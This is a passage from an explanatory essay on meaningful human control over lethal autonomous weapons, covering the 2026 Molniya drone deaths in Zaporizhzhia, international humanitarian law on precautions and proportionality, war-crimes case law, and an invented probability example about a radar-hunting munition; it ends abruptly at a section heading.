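# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons and the information available to operators

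## What is an autonomous weapon, and what is meaningful human control?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The category includes land mines and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, as well as newer drones with image-recognition software. UN documents call the lethal ones "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about an attack, and keep enough judgement and power to intervene, for the decision to be theirs. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its government's policy on such weapons. Much of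 the argument since then has been about what users know, because they commit themselves to an attack before they can tell exactly what the weapon will hit.

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officers and drone experts examined the wreckage, and The New York Times published their findings. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), they found that operators had directed the drone to the petrol station, where onboard software was to choose the target. The developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone never reached one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI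 drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The person who launched the drone presumably knew where the petrol station was, and perhaps what sort of object the software would look for. The aircraft had a camera but no antenna, as Meduza (2026) noted in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians*, so it could not send pictures back or receive orders. After launch, the operator could not find out which tank the software had picked or who was standing beside it, and could not call off the attack. According to the Ukrainian account, the three people died because the aircraft flew into a building, and neither a person nor the software had targeted them. A pilot with a video link might also have crashed the aircraft, but would have had some chance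 of seeing the building first.

The case for calling this drone autonomous rests on evidence from one side in the war. Investigators cite the missing antennas and the radio silence of about six drones flying together. They also found Nvidia minicomputers with unencrypted memory that held images of the terrain and code specifying what to attack. Press accounts differ on where the code came from. Meduza reports that investigators read the module of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the data to drones that had failed to explode. The Times's reporters photographed the modules in two other aircraft, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. This evidence makes a good case that Russia is testing autonomous drones, and a somewhat weaker case that the drone that killed three people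 was one of them.

### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and decision-support systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and has asked governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. It does not have to use artificial intelligence, so a mine that explodes under a certain weight meets the definition. Governments in the CCW have been negotiating their own characterisation, but the ICRC's has the advantage of making clear that users "do not choose, and likely will not know", which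 person or object will trigger the strike.

The Harpy, an Israeli-made drone that hunts radars, is a long-established example. It can search for up to nine hours and strikes a radar that it detects transmitting, without an operator selecting that radar, according to Nautiyal (2025) in *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan*. Writing for the news agency ANI, she reported that India used Harpys against Pakistani air defences in May 2025. India's defence ministry confirmed attacks on radars without naming the weapon, and TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025) named a related model, the Harop, as a likely candidate. Whoever launches a Harpy knows the target profile, a transmitting radar, and the search area, but which radar it strikes and when depend partly on when the enemy switches one on.

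A remotely piloted drone such as Britain's Reaper can look much the same from the ground, but a person chooses each target. The British government told Parliament in 2012, in a statement reproduced by Article 36, that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from its flight crew. By then British crews had fired 293 Hellfire missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided bombs from Reapers.

Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. One example is the Israeli military's Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to intelligence analysts as possible targets. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons, though it warns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that people may rely too heavily on the output. The distinction matters legally and practically because a person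 using a decision-support system can still look at a particular target and refuse to attack it, although they may not know enough to do so.

Some weapons are borderline cases. Russia and Ukraine both use machine vision at scale to keep a drone on a target that its operator has already picked, and the ICRC does not count this "locking on" as the relevant kind of autonomy. The Molniya does fall under the ICRC's definition, because a match between camera images and a general class of object was to trigger the strike, and the operator could not know which object it would be. One could still liken this to locking on by saying that the operator picked the petrol station as the target and the software merely chose an aim point within it. The more broadly the target is described, the easier it is to claim that a human chose it.

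### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often classify these weapons by a person's position in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target, as with the Reaper. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard examples are defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot. At least 30 countries had such systems by 2015, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes between activation and strike, as with the Molniya. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) believed the three deaths it caused were the first Russia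 had inflicted without a human in the loop.

These labels record when a person can act but not what the person knows. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, illustrate this with an example from earlier writers. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person is in the loop, since every shot requires a press, but has no idea what the weapon is firing at or why.

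A person "on the loop", who supervises a weapon and can intervene, can also have little real control. The ICRC (2019) told governments that supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off were absolute minimum requirements, that the design had to leave time for a person to use them, and that even this was "no panacea". Conversely, a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers, and may be unable to recall the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control, because a trained pilot understands how the missile behaves and where it is likely to fail, and has judged that this engagement is lawful. Someone who fires a weapon that can't be recalled in a well-understood setting can be better informed than someone who supervises a weapon in a crowded city.

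### The legal rules and the people who apply them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- Distinction: the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
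- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect the target, must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that would cause disproportionate harm. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, stresses that they must therefore be in a position to assess that harm.

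Attackers cannot weigh harm they have no means of expecting, or verify a target they cannot identify. They therefore need some knowledge to follow the rules, though how much the law requires is harder to determine.

Responsibility for gathering and using that knowledge is divided among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the sensors, the training data and the technical form of the target profile. They also decide what the operator will see on screen and whether anyone can abort an attack. The commander decides whether to use the weapon, against what kind of target, over what area and for how long. The operator activates the weapon and, as far as its design allows, supervises and stops it. In a small unit, one person may be both commander and operator. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the choice to target propane tanks was built into the software before launch. Press accounts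 describe operators sending the drone to the petrol station but do not identify who chose that location.

No single person in this chain needs complete information. Horowitz and Scharre observe that a pilot who bombs a planned target today relies on lawyers, staff officers and commanders who examined it earlier, and that each is responsible for his or her own part. They add that this reliance must not become blind trust. Knowledge is divided more sharply with autonomous weapons, since a developer who understands the software may know nothing about the street where it will operate, and a commander may know the street but have only a manual for the software.

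### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine paper. In it, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry held that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

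Article 36 replied that the promise was too weak to exclude any weapon. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a government could call any weapon "under human control". The group therefore added the word "meaningful" and demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. It named three requirements: information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

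Article 36 accepted that some automatic weapons already operated within limits. It noted that the case for lawful use of ship-mounted missile defences rested on the operator both understanding what the sensors would react to and controlling where or for how long they were active. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set that area or duration.

Later in 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The idea had become a major theme by May 2014, when CCW governments held their first talks on the subject. At that meeting the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked for much more than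 Article 36 had. It said a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre thought this standard described a kind of control that had rarely if ever existed in war. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not recall a projectile after launching it. Horowitz and Scharre instead examined weapons that people already use without controversy and identified three components of meaningful control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators,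 so that control over it is effective.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates, worked from the general question of what it takes to control any technology. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. They began with two premises: that most people find a machine applying force with no human control unacceptable, and that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, without understanding, does not amount to control. From there they derived four elements:

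- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Their second element states the need for knowledge more plainly than anything else in these accounts, but their other elements depend on knowledge too. Transparency matters because it lets a user question the system, and action is timely only if the user starts the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant.

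The person with the light bulb would lack meaningful control under all of these definitions, but they might differ on the Molniya. Launching it was a positive act, which satisfies one of Article 36's requirements. The missing antenna alone would make it fail the robot arms control group's standard. Roff and Moyes ask for some means of timely intervention but allow that another system, rather than a person, might provide it. Horowitz and Scharre do not require a means of recall, so on their account the questions would be whether the operators knew enough about the surroundings of the petrol station to judge the attack lawful, and whether anyone had tested the drone well enough to know how it would fly among apartment blocks. The testing was probably inadequate, since the drone was experimental and hit an apartment block.

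These differences stem from a dispute about what the phrase is for. Some see meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps people obey existing law. Others see it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every rule of IHL and still be unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre took no side, but they treated information as sufficient if it lets a person judge lawfulness. Someone who holds the second view has reason to ask for more information than that.

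### The complaint that "meaningful" is vague

Horowitz and Scharre also warned that without a definition the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It could shift the debate from control to the word "meaningful", make the problem seem settled, and lead to bad policy if governments put it in an agreement without defining it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research raised a more specific concern in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* (2014). Article 36 had specified control over individual attacks, but others were repeating the phrase without saying this, and could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or attacks.

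Roff and Moyes replied that critics who focused on the word "meaningful" had misunderstood its purpose, which is to show that governments still have to decide what form of control they require. That decision is political as well as technical. Leaving the details open let people with different views talk and look for agreement. This argument has some merit. Within about a year, the phrase went from a paper on British doctrine by the campaign group Article 36 to the centre of the first UN talks. Article 36 also said that "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement would express the same idea, and the United States already used a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the vagueness and how much from the appeal of the idea.

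The reply is more convincing about the word "meaningful" than about the failure to specify what humans must control. Governments can bargain over how much control is enough only if they mean control of the same thing, and a promise of control over "weapon systems" repeats the assurance that Article 36 had found empty in 2013. Roff and Moyes saw this danger. They argued that if the term "attack" stretches to cover many strikes across a wide area over a long period, the commander has less information about each strike, until prediction becomes impossible, even though a human ordered "the attack".

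The proposed definitions have some of the same difficulty, because "adequate", "sufficient" and "accurate" information all need a measure. Horowitz and Scharre treat information as sufficient if it is enough to judge an attack lawful, which is more definite than anything in the 2013 paper. But there is no formula for proportionality, and Article 36 had already pointed out that nobody can state in general when civilian harm outweighs military advantage. The law therefore leaves commanders to decide partly by their own judgement how much information is enough.

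## What must a commander know before an attack, and what does autonomy put out of reach?

Commanders must decide how much information is enough, but the law sets a standard by which others can judge their decision. Most of that standard is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits attacks directed at civilians, as well as indiscriminate attacks, which strike civilians and military objectives without distinction. It also prohibits disproportionate attacks, and the test of proportionality weighs the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions when they check targets and choose weapons. They must also give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several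 targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

Many of these duties extend only to what is "feasible", which the ICRC takes to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under fire can find out less than a headquarters planning next week's air strike, so the law expects less of it. Commanders must still use all the sources reasonably available to them, keep the information current until launch, and keep collecting it during the attack where they can. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after the attack has begun, so commanders cannot meet it through advance orders alone.

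### The reasonable commander

The best-known case about a commander's mistaken belief is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. His troops removed the population of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, bridges, ports and communication lines. Rendulic said he had expected Soviet forces to follow him in strength, but they did not pursue him as far as he expected. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints its judgment. Rendulic knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, usable land routes and ships that could land men behind his lines. He knew little about their intentions, partly because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges accepted that the danger had not existed,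 but held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to him at the time. They found that he could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was urgently necessary, and acquitted him of this charge.

Honesty alone would be a weak standard, since commanders could meet it by not asking questions. The same tribunal rejected that excuse when it convicted Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in occupied southeastern Europe. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the judges held that a commanding general who receives inadequate reports must demand better ones and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence. The ruling concerned crimes in occupied territory, not the planning of an attack, but the difference between List's ignorance and Rendulic's matters for autonomous weapons. Rendulic, by his own account, could not find out what he needed to know, whereas List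 had reports available to him.

Rendulic's account was probably untrue. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by the legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi, summarises work by historians, lawyers and ethicists who re-examined the case. The historians found that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary but regarded devastating the whole region as a distraction from his retreat. The head of the German occupation in Norway had proposed it for political reasons, and Rendulic carried it out after Hitler ordered it. The judges accepted his account without question and did not work out what he could reasonably have learned about each place at each stage of the retreat.

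The rule against judging commanders in hindsight is still accepted, even though the facts behind it were doubtful, but lawyers have added to it. Hayashi reports that a commander's error must now be objectively reasonable as well as honest to be excused. Attackers act unreasonably if they make a mistake because they failed to check the information they had.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, applied a test of this kind to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. According to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a digest of the trial judgment, a court should ask whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges pointed out that the treaty refers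 to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, not to what actually happened. They also cited Germany's declaration, made when it ratified the Protocol, that nobody should judge these decisions with hindsight.

This standard can count against commanders as well as for them. Half the victims of one shelling of Sarajevo were soldiers, but the ICTY judges still found that the attack had clearly been expected, when it was planned, to cause excessive civilian harm. In principle, a commander who launches an attack expecting excessive civilian deaths breaks the rule on proportionality even if the civilians survive. A commander who has properly checked a building and reasonably believes it is empty does not break the rule if a family turns out to have been hiding in the cellar.

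The law requires commanders to act on a reasonable expectation, formed from information that a careful person in their position would have gathered. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly every attack, because enemies hide and civilians move about. Judging commanders by results would give them no guidance, because they do not know the results when they have to decide.

Whether a commander took adequate precautions with an autonomous weapon depends partly on what counts as available information. Suppose a drone kills a family beside a radar four hours after launch. The commander may truthfully say that nobody at headquarters could have known the family was there, but the commander chose a weapon that made it impossible to know. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an available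 piloted drone would have let someone look at the site before the strike, the rules may have required the commander to use it. This seems right, because otherwise a commander could lower the standard of care by choosing a weapon that sends back less information.

Whose information a court considers also matters. Hayashi describes an argument by the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale that armed forces distribute knowledge unevenly and sometimes withhold it from their own people. Drone operators can hardly exceed their authority to examine all the data behind a target, so whether their beliefs are reasonable may depend on how their superiors formed those superiors' own beliefs. The same would apply to an operator who activates an autonomous weapon within limits someone else has set.

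### Control over a weapon's effects

Customary law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also prohibits using an otherwise lawful weapon when the user cannot direct it or limit its effects in this way. One of the ICRC's examples is a weapon that attacks troop carriers, activated in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC argues from these rules that people who use a weapon must have control over its effects. Because people cannot limit effects they cannot foresee, users must be able to anticipate, in the actual conditions of the attack, what the weapon may strike and what will happen when it does.

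Commanders need to know how the weapon's sensors work, which readings match the target profile and how the weapon can fail. They also need to know whether darkness, bad weather or enemy deception changes its behaviour. In the ICRC's comparison, a commander who does not know how a satellite-guided bomb navigates cannot tell what it will do when the enemy transmits false signals. The ICRC considers activating a weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike to be an indiscriminate attack, comparable to firing blind. Some machine-learning systems are so opaque that users may never be able to gain the knowledge required.

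The argument also depends on when an attack begins. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, reports that some lawyers think an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a particular target. The study itself holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone or anything in the area that fits the target profile. The ICRC has since taken the same position, and adds that each engagement of a separate target is a separate attack. On this view, a weapon that can hit four radars makes up to four attacks, all of which begin when someone activates it.

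The point at which an attack begins determines when a person needs the information. If an attack began only at detection, no human would assess it, because by then the weapon operates without one. If it begins at activation, users must assess every strike that might follow before they activate the weapon and ensure, in the ICRC's words, that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. This duty applies throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, and users must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

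Read literally, a duty to vet every possible strike would bring back the demand for certainty that the courts have avoided, because any weapon might conceivably hit a child who has wandered onto a firing range. The ICRC's qualification about foreseeable changes makes the duty more manageable, and elsewhere in its paper the ICRC asks for prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Commanders could meet the duty without knowing which of twelve radars a weapon will hit, provided they know that all twelve stand inside guarded military bases and that nothing else in the area transmits a similar signal.

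The ICRC's basic inference is that someone has to judge whether a strike is lawful, so if no person will be involved after activation, a person has to make that judgement beforehand. This is hard to reject without arguing that a machine can make part of the judgement, as some lawyers do. Not every detail of the ICRC's conclusions is settled law, and it acknowledges that governments disagree about which limits follow from existing rules.

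### What the user does not know at launch

Boulanin and colleagues describe autonomy as separating a decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. They distinguish this from physical remoteness alone. A Reaper crew may be thousands of kilometres from a target and still watch it until the missile lands, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may be much closer but not know, when activating it, what it will strike. Hours or days can pass between activation and the strike, and for some weapons months. Some of the information behind the strike is even older, because developers set the target profile before anyone knew where the weapon would be used.

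Under the law, some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature, while others become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A hotel is a lawful target only in some circumstances, such as while it houses troops and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so a target profile based on its appearance would still match after it had regained its protection. A tank is much less likely to change status. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, and in August 2026 it asked negotiators to restore this restriction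 to their draft.

The problem is worse when the target is a person, whose status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may make much the same movements as one preparing to fire it. A white flag is also ambiguous. Belgium and France are among the governments that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A commander who activates a weapon in the morning cannot know whether the soldier who triggers it in the afternoon will be fighting, wounded or surrendering. For this reason, among others, the ICRC calls for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

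A commander must know when a weapon will strike, because an object is a military objective only if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Destroying a radar may be valuable on the morning of an air raid and nearly pointless after a ceasefire, although the radar itself has not changed. If the reason for the attack disappears while an autonomous weapon is still searching, the weapon will keep searching unless someone can tell it to stop.

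Expected civilian harm depends on the place and time of the strike, and the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither precisely. Commanders must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, however far away or late they occur. In a city, for instance, damage to essential infrastructure can harm people far from the explosion. A commander who doesn't know where the strike will occur cannot tell which infrastructure is at risk.

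Some of this uncertainty would matter less if the user could keep watching and change the order. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that most loitering munitions, drones that circle an area while they search for a target, were meant to operate under supervision, either through the weapon's own sensors and radio or through separate surveillance. When communications fail, the operator may lose the view of the target, the ability to abort, or both. If only the video fails, the operator can still stop the attack but has no particular reason to. If another aircraft sees a bus arrive while the munition is out of contact, the operator has good reason to stop the attack but cannot. In either case the judgement made at launch stands, although the operator would have changed it with a working link. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so its operator could not change that judgement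 once it took off.

Designers can plan for such failures. The ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism on weapons that users cannot supervise or stop, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose. Governments agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines had to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Such mechanisms limit how long a weapon can act on an outdated judgement, though they give the commander no new information about the target. But if a munition shuts down whenever it loses contact, an enemy could defeat it by jamming its radio, which gives armed forces a reason to build weapons that keep operating without contact.

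The judgement at launch would be difficult even if nothing changed afterwards, because it has to cover many possible strikes. A commander attacking a known target compares the harm expected at one place and time with the advantage of destroying one thing. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that comparison for everything that might match the target profile. The result can be very different for two identical radars if one protects the front line and the other stands disused beside a village school. The two strikes might look acceptable on average, even though the one beside the school would be unlawful by itself.

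The ICRC wants commanders to consider each strike separately unless the strikes belong together, as they may when several munitions are used against radars in an operation against an air-defence system. A commander may then take account of what each strike contributes to the whole operation. Some governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, hold more generally that commanders should judge the military advantage of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC replies that such an attack must still be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could weigh the harm from any strike against the benefits of an entire campaign.

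### An invented example: a munition that hunts radars

This example and its numbers are invented. A commander knows of a site from which an enemy military radar sometimes transmits. A reconnaissance flight finds no civilians there, and the commander immediately launches a loitering munition that will dive on the radar when it detects the signal. Civilians arrive at the site at random, at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. If the rate is constant and the arrivals are independent, the chance that nobody has arrived after *t* hours is exp(−0.2*t*).

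After half an hour this chance is about 90%, and after six hours it is about 30%. If the commander sends four munitions to four such sites, the chance that nobody has arrived at any of them is exp(−0.8*t*), which falls much faster:

| Hours since the survey | Nobody has arrived at one site | Nobody has arrived at any of four sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 82% | 45% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
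| 6 | 30% | 1% |

At launch the commander does not know which row of the table will apply, because that depends on when the enemy switches on the radar. Suppose the munition can search for six hours and the radar is equally likely to come on at any moment. The chance that nobody will have arrived at a single site by the time of the strike is about 58%, but this is an average over very different cases. A strike in the first few minutes would carry almost no risk of hitting a newcomer, while by the final hour somebody would more likely than not have arrived. On the ICRC's argument, the commander has to be satisfied that the late strike would be lawful too, which the average does not show.

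A commander cannot judge from these percentages alone whether the attack is proportionate. An "arrival" might be one shepherd or a bus with forty passengers, and destroying the radar might save a squadron or achieve very little. Boulanin and colleagues note that many experts agree statistical tools can support this judgement but cannot replace it.

The result also depends heavily on assumptions that the commander would have to check. If fighting nearby drives families onto the road past the site, the rate might rise to two arrivals an hour, and the chance that nobody has come within half an hour would drop to 37%. But the formula also treats the survey as invalid after a single arrival, even if the visitor has since left. If people stay for an hour on average, the chance that the site is empty levels off at about 82%, however long the munition waits. A six-hour-old survey is therefore a poor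 guide to a place where displaced people are settling, but a much better one to a place where people only pass through. To know which kind of place it is, the commander needs some knowledge of how civilians live there, as well as whether the site was empty this morning.

### How limits on use restore knowledge

Commanders can recover much of the missing knowledge by limiting what the weapon can do. Boulanin and colleagues group the possible measures into controls on how the weapon operates, controls on its environment, and controls that let a person supervise it and intervene. The ICRC would require most of these measures.

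In the example, the target type is a military radar, which is a military objective by nature, so the commander can be fairly confident that whatever the munition hits will be a lawful target, if its sensor can tell military radars from civilian ones. Limiting the target type does not help the commander judge who is beside the radar, but limiting the duration does. If the munition has to stop searching after half an hour, the chance that nobody has arrived never falls below 90%. A limit on area keeps the munition to the site that the reconnaissance flight surveyed, which prevents it from striking a radar in a place nobody has looked at. A limit on the number of strikes keeps the commander in the middle column of the table rather than the right-hand one.

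Control over the environment can make a long search acceptable. If the site lies inside a fenced base and civilians arrive at a rate of only 0.01 an hour, there is still about a 94% chance that none has arrived after six hours. A single time limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore be difficult to write, because a commander may be better informed after six hours over empty sea than after ten minutes over a market. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the permissible duration and area depend on the weapon and the place, and that where civilians are concentrated a commander could not rely on planning assumptions alone.

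Supervision adds fresh information instead of making the old information last longer. An operator who can see the site and stop the munition in time does not have to rely on the morning's survey. Boulanin and colleagues think the law seems to require such supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. The ICRC adds that when commanders can choose between autonomous weapons, the duty to take precautions may oblige them to use the one an operator can quickly switch off. But people are often bad at noticing and reacting to a problem when a machine has been running without trouble for hours.

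Armed forces already apply many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them. Air-defence units also use radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away while a system is active. Such limits are therefore practicable, at least for defence, but they are harder to accept for a weapon that has to search for its targets. An enemy who knows that a munition searches for only half an hour can avoid it by leaving the radar off for forty minutes. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, which is useful because radar crews try to wait it out.

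Limits also help only as long as they hold. Armies tried to keep civilians away from landmines with fences and warning signs, and a 1996 protocol to the CCW legally required such measures for some mines. These measures did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 a large majority of governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. A commander who relies on a fence needs to know it will still be standing when the weapon strikes.

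### Artillery, mines and better sensors

One objection, in line with Horowitz and Scharre's remark about the catapult, is that soldiers have always attacked using old information. An artillery crew may fire at coordinates that an observer reported an hour ago. If the crew shelled the site in the example six hours after the survey, the chance that nobody had arrived would be the same 30%. Old information is therefore not a problem unique to autonomous weapons, and it would be inconsistent to condemn an autonomous munition for a risk that people accept from a gun.

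The artillery commander can still do more about it, because he or she chooses the place and, to within a minute or so, the time. If the survey is six hours old, the commander can order another one just before firing, and can stop after the first shells if an observer reports civilians. The user of the munition has to commit before knowing when it will strike, and can't check the area just before the strike without a working link. The objection is strongest against people who would ban every weapon that strikes after a delay, and weaker against the ICRC, which mostly asks for limits that would keep the delay short or the surroundings stable.

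Mines are a closer comparison, since they are autonomous weapons and can wait for months. Their history gives some support to both sides. Governments first restricted mines and then banned anti-personnel mines, which suggests they did not think the general rules on attacks were enough. But they did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions also exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. Governments have thus accepted some weapons that strike objects no person has individually chosen, on condition that their design limits what they can do.

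Another objection is that the weapon may have better information than the commander. The munition is at the site when it strikes, whereas the commander's survey may be hours old. Suppose it has a camera and software that detect a newcomer and call off the attack in 80% of the cases in which someone has arrived. After six hours, the chance that someone has arrived and the weapon strikes anyway falls from 70% to 14%. A human observer might do worse. Hayashi notes that plentiful and accurate intelligence in Afghanistan and Iraq did little to prevent soldiers' mistakes caused by negligence, poor judgement and fatigue.

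Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. At a workshop in 2019, Boulanin and colleagues heard some experts argue that the need for human control reflects the present state of technology and will shrink as weapons become more sophisticated. On this view, a commander must choose the weapon carefully and take all feasible precautions, but can leave the rest to a sufficiently good machine. One can likewise read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without requiring a human to do it. Other experts replied that the law requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to make judgements of value and context, however capable the weapon is. Article 57's wording gives them some support, since it addresses these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Both groups agreed that, for now, users would need to control at least the weapon's operation, its environment and their own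 interaction with it.

The case for sensors is strongest where the missing information is something a sensor can measure, such as whether a person is standing next to a radar. It is weaker where the user needs to know what the person is doing there, or whether a particular death would be excessive relative to what the strike would achieve. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machines could outperform people at recognising objects in narrow conditions but struggled with intent and context. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but someone still has to decide in advance which readings should stop an attack, and that decision is subject to the same uncertainty about the future as the rest of the commander's plan.

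The ICRC accepts that a weapon's technical features matter when commanders choose between weapons, but denies that those features alone satisfy the duty of precaution. In the example, the commander can rely on the camera's 80% detection rate only if somebody has measured how often the camera misses people in similar light and terrain, including people who are indoors or under trees. If it detected only 20% of arrivals, the chance of striking even though someone had arrived would be 56% after six hours, and a shorter search would have been safer.

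## How far can anyone predict or explain what an opaque targeting system will do?

The 80% detection rate in the radar example would have to come from tests, because nobody could work it out by reading the camera's software. An engineer can examine a mine's fuse and say what weight will set it off, but weapons that recognise objects in images usually rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no person chose. People call such a program opaque, or a "black box", because users, and often developers, cannot tell why it produced a particular output. They can still measure how often it is right, and the main disagreement about opaque weapons is over how useful that measurement is.

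### How a classifier turns sensor data into a target

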